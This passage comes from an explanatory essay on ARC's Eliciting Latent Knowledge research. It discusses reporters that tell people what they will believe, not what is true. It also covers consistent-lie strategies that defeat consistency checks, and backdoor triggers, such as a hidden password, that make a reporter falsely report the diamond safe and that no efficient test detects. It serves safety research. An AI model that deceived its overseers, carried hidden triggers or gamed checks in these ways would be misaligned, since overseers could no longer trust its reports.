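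The breaker then imagines a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "still there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter gets a lower penalty than the translator but misses the theft.

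Another penalty targets reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works with only one predictor and produces gibberish with any other. The simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. But a bad reporter could evade the penalty by carrying a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. That description can be short if the predictor is simple, for example if it applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms.

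All these arguments depend on how the costs of translation and simulation compare as the predictor grows. An experimenter could measure this as follows.

1. Build a simulated vault whose software records where the diamond is, and choose an overseer who sees only blurred footage.
2. Train predictors of several sizes on the same footage, from ten million parameters to ten billion, say.
3. For each predictor, find the smallest reporter that gives the recorded answers and the smallest that gives the overseer's answers.
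4. Compare how the sizes and running times of the two reporters grow with the predictor.

The overseer should also have AI assistance in some runs. In its report, the Alignment Research Center uses the human simulator to represent people with the best assistance they can get, and allows that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to beat the translator.

If the experiment finds a small reporter that translates correctly, that proves translation doesn't require a large one. If it finds only large ones, that doesn't prove translation requires a large reporter, because there may be a smaller one that nobody found. The same is true of simulation. If the translators in the experiment grow quickly while the simulators do not, that supports ARC's premise without proving it.

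Existing probes suggest that translation does not become much harder with model size, at least for some facts. Llama 3.1 represents each token with 4,096 numbers per layer in its 8-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in its 70-billion-parameter version. A linear probe therefore needs only twice as many weights on a model almost nine times as large, and Canavan and colleagues' probe for malicious commands was more accurate on the larger model. But people already knew and had words for the facts these probes detect, and the comparison does not measure how hard it is to simulate a person.

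Some of ARC's prizewinners proposed keeping the penalty on direct translation low by training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Training would penalise the difference between one reporter and the next instead of the complexity of the final one. For a simple predictor, the direct translator may well be the simplest reporter. After that, updating it for the next predictor should always require a smaller change than switching to a human simulator.

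The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that a predictor might acquire a second, different way of predicting and give it a small weight at first. The translator would then need a new set of rules all at once, and adding a human simulator just for the new part could be easier. Experimenters can look for such jumps by saving many copies of a predictor during training and measuring how much the translator has to change from one copy to the next. Frequent jumps would be evidence for ARC's counterexample. Finding none would make the proposal look more practical, but a predictor that jumps would still be plausible unless something in the training prevented it.

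### Concepts that people do not share

Translation could also be hard because the predictor's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, is too different from ours. Christiano and colleagues encountered this difficulty with a method called imitative generalisation. The builder searches for the change to people's model of the world that would best help them predict the footage, and people then use the improved model to label scenes. But the best model might not include concepts like "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict what the camera will show, but not to say whether anyone stole anything.

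The predictor might model the world in terms of atoms or vibrating strings. It might also use higher-level concepts than ours, making long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never mention what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but do not expect the physical ones to occur. They worry much more about a mess of computations that people would not recognise as concepts at all. In 2021, they could recognise some of what happened inside large language models, but there was a good deal they could not recognise, and they thought that models might become harder to understand as they became more capable than people.

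A small example comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, and found that linear probes did badly at detecting from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. The model's concept differed from the one the first researchers had tried, but translating between the two only required swapping the colours after every move.

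An experimenter could test whether larger models are harder to translate by choosing a fact that matters for a model's predictions and measuring how much of the model's use of that fact depends on what a probe reads. Suppose a predictor's loss rises by 10 units when it has no information about tampering, but by only 3 when the experimenter erases what the probe reads. The other 7 units must then depend on information about tampering in a form the probe misses. If even the best probes people could devise missed a larger share as models grew, ARC's worry would look more realistic.

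Interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their outputs, provides less evidence about this trend than one might expect. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, points out that researchers who identify a mechanism in GPT-2 Small usually do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or even in the same model trained from a different random seed. Induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, are an exception, because researchers have followed them through training and across many settings. Recognisable structure can also mislead. The paper's example is selective neurons, which seem easy to interpret because they respond mainly to one kind of input, but turned out to be left over from early training.

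Some alignment optimists expect that alien concepts will never be a problem in practice. If translation stayed easy as models grew, that would be good evidence for their view, and developers might reasonably rely on simpler methods. But the evidence would be about typical models, so it would not rule out the worst case.

Another experiment would be more directly relevant to the worst case. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could recognise a correct translation, even for a very alien predictor. They compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. People might need a few years to work out which parts of the program correspond to everyday objects, but the right answer could then "click into place". They would like to describe how people would recognise the correct translation for any predictor.

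An experimenter could give teams a network with unfamiliar internal concepts and several proposed translations of them, only one of which was correct. If the teams often accepted a wrong translation, that would be evidence against using people's ability to recognize the correct one as a training signal. If they always chose correctly, researchers could try to work out which property of the correct translation let the teams recognize it, and whether every correct translation must have that property.

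### The cost of consistent lies

A builder can also penalise a reporter for giving inconsistent answers about different scenes. Christiano and colleagues suspect that consistent lies are always possible, so their case for this penalty depends on making such lies harder to produce than honest answers.

If each check compares ten scenes chosen at random from a million, there are about 3 × 10⁵³ possible combinations, too many for a dishonest reporter to prepare for each one. It needs a single false story that is consistent across all the scenes, and working one out might take more computation than looking up the truth.

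The breaker replies that the story only has to satisfy people, so the work it takes depends mostly on how people think and what they check, not on the size of the predictor. If translation takes more work as the predictor grows, lying consistently eventually takes less work than translating. This argument uses the earlier premise about the amount of work required, but applies it to a different kind of bad reporter.

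Abram Demski, another prizewinner, proposed a check based on cause and effect. The builder finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that switches the reporter's answer from "still there" to "gone". The builder then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and asks the reporter other questions, such as whether the pedestal is empty. If the reporter reads the predictor's real representation of the diamond, its other answers should change to match.

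The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small part of the predictor's state. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone alters it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a hypothetical event, such as the diamond being gone, and simulates a person imagining that event. Altering this part is a much smaller change than altering the predictor's real representation of the diamond, so the builder's procedure selects the smaller change. The reporter's other answers are then perfectly consistent with each other.

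An experimenter could test a check by training a reporter to cheat, rewarding it for passing the check while giving wrong answers about hidden thefts in a simulated vault. The experimenter would then compare the cheat's size and running time with those of an honest reporter, for predictors of several sizes. A small, fast cheat would show that the check fails. If several teams tried hard and every cheat they found became larger or slower as the predictor grew, the check would look promising. For the worst case, researchers would also need an argument that no smaller or faster cheat exists, for instance a proof that lying consistently requires solving a problem known to be hard.

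The theorems about contrast-consistent search prove that one very weak check is inadequate, since any yes-no feature can pass it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a related problem with training language models on their own answers that score well on consistency. In most of the experiments, the rate of misaligned behaviour varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores, and training without any selection by score often worked as well or better. These models were not reporters for a predictor, but the result suggests that a consistency score may have little to do with the property people care about.

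### Estimating behaviour without samples

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) current programme challenges a different premise, that developers can learn how a network behaves on untried inputs only by testing more of them. ARC wants to watch a model during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use the record to estimate how often the finished model will do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. They could notice the risk without the model ever behaving catastrophically in a test.

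ARC calls such an estimate "mechanistic" if it does not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs and outputs 0 or 1. A rough argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate counts a 1 only for the tested inputs, so it is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, this is a terrible estimate. ARC answers that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator needs to be given it.

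An explanation can also make it possible to estimate a probability with far less computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without this knowledge, they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe once.

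The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that explanations always make up for the lack of samples. It says that for every network architecture there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

and the estimator takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so the estimator has to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of work.

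Without a further condition, an explanation could satisfy the conjecture by simply stating the average, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version of the conjecture concerns explanations that people can actually find. In this version, for any training procedure, a second procedure can monitor it and produce the explanation in a similar amount of time. If both took equally long, training and explaining a model would take twice as much computation as training alone. Neither version is fully formal, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic".

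The principle is a worst-case claim because it covers every setting of the weights, but the results so far concern averages over random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The paper estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

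Their method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The lowest-order cumulants are the means, variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method starts from the cumulants of the inputs, approximates how each layer changes them, and reads off the mean at the end. Keeping more orders of cumulants generally gives a better estimate but takes longer.

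For a network with *n* units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only *n*/ε² if the network is wide enough, ε is small enough and each unit's function is a polynomial. In experiments with 256 units per layer and a more common function, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that kept cumulants up to the fourth order started to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

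### Rare outputs and trained networks

Sampling is worst at estimating how often rare events happen, which is the difficulty with hidden thefts. Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by changing the last function in their networks to output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. A sample of that size would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

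Earlier experiments used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on this work, reports that methods using the model's internals also beat naive sampling in these experiments. The best methods, however, used a more targeted form of sampling, searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output, much as testers look for failures.

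Nobody has a formula for checking whether a reporter's answer is false, as they do for checking whether a number exceeds 3. The SmartVault's owner could use a rare-output estimate to predict how often the reporter will output "gone", but not how often it will output "still there" after a theft. To identify such failures, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on a separate catastrophe detector in its scheme, perhaps built from other AI models, and acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. Better estimates would therefore not resolve the central difficulty of ELK unless they came with a better way to define failure.

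The explanations might provide one. Suppose a model discovers a fact about transistors that no human knows. Under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) approach, the explanation would record the fact when the model learns it, and the estimator could then use it to judge a plan that exploits it. An ARC researcher agrees, very loosely, that this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. This would remove the knowledge gap that makes the human simulator fail, but so far it is only a hope.

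The method of Wu and colleagues depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to keep. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would be a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights. ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained.

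The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since opened a public contest to improve its estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest covers only random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts it, says the existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

The most informative result would be an estimator that matched sampling on trained networks, with the compute needed to explain a network staying proportional to the compute needed to train it as networks grew. This would still be evidence only about networks that ordinary training produces. But if researchers also understood why the estimator worked, they might be able to extend the argument to every training procedure, as the conjecture requires. Success on random networks alone, however deep, would be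 weak evidence, because the concern is about what trained networks know.

Failure would mainly count against ARC's programme, since ELK might have a solution that does not use explanations of this kind. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and that if the programme fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

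### Structure hidden in the weights

A finished network may be impossible to explain even if it has plenty of structure. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, a way to rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated this way, studying them would be no better than testing the network from outside.

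Suppose a reporter answers honestly unless the scene contains a particular 128-bit password, in which case it always says the diamond is safe. Someone who tests it on a trillion random passwords has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the right one. Reading the code might not reveal the password either, because the program can store only a scrambled version of it, then scramble each input the same way and compare the two. The reader would still see that the program checks for a password, unless obfuscation hid the comparison as well.

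In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger, called a backdoor, that no efficient test of the classifier's outputs will reveal. For some simple types of network, the trainer can also hide the backdoor from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training.

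The breaker can also use obfuscation against some of the contest entries. Several entrants wanted to recognise the human simulator by how easily somebody could adapt it to predict other human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center answered with a human simulator so scrambled that nobody could adapt it to anything. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but if simulating a person is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than the translator.

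ARC proposes to get around obfuscation by watching training, when the structure first enters the weights. The training history can contain a lot of information. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random seed are enough to reproduce the enormous list of weights in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by playing against itself. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that whoever watches training also has to know where its random numbers came from. The version of ARC's conjecture that covers training meets this condition, because the procedure that produces the explanation receives the same random seed as the training.

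An experimenter could measure how much it helps to observe training by planting backdoors in a set of networks and asking two teams to find them. One team would receive only the finished weights, and the other would also receive the training data, the random seeds and copies of the networks saved throughout training. If the second team found many more of the backdoors, that would support ARC's plan. If it did no better, the record of training might be as hard to interpret as the finished network, at least with present tools.

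Planted backdoors show that weights can contain hidden structure, but a person put it there. ELK concerns reporters produced by a developer's own training procedure, so the breaker still has to argue that this procedure could plausibly produce an obfuscated one. Evidence that ordinary training sometimes hides structure in this way would greatly strengthen his case. Evidence that it never has so far would be reassuring about typical models, but the same training might behave differently under a penalty that rewards reporters for being hard to recognise. The proofs about backdoors apply directly to a developer who downloads a finished model from somebody else, because he can't observe how it was trained.

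### Good footage for the wrong reason

ARC once hoped to solve ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why a predictor usually forecasts footage of the diamond, they could notice when it did so for another reason. Normally the reason would be that the diamond is on the pedestal, but after a hidden theft it would be the fake screen. The owner could then reject the plan knowing only that the usual explanation did not apply, without translating the predictor's concepts.

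A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking only for himself, says that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He cannot say how the technique would work, and does not think anyone else at ARC can either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models do well.

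This limits what experiments on the technique can show. Johnston and colleagues could test particular detectors on quirky models, but not the general claim, because nobody has defined "the same reason". Suppose the vault's owner replaces the camera with a newer one, so the footage now has a slightly different cause. A detector that flagged this change would be useless, but one that ignored every change of this size might also ignore the fake screen. A precise conjecture would have to specify which changes count as a different reason, and the breaker could then look for a theft that this definition misses.
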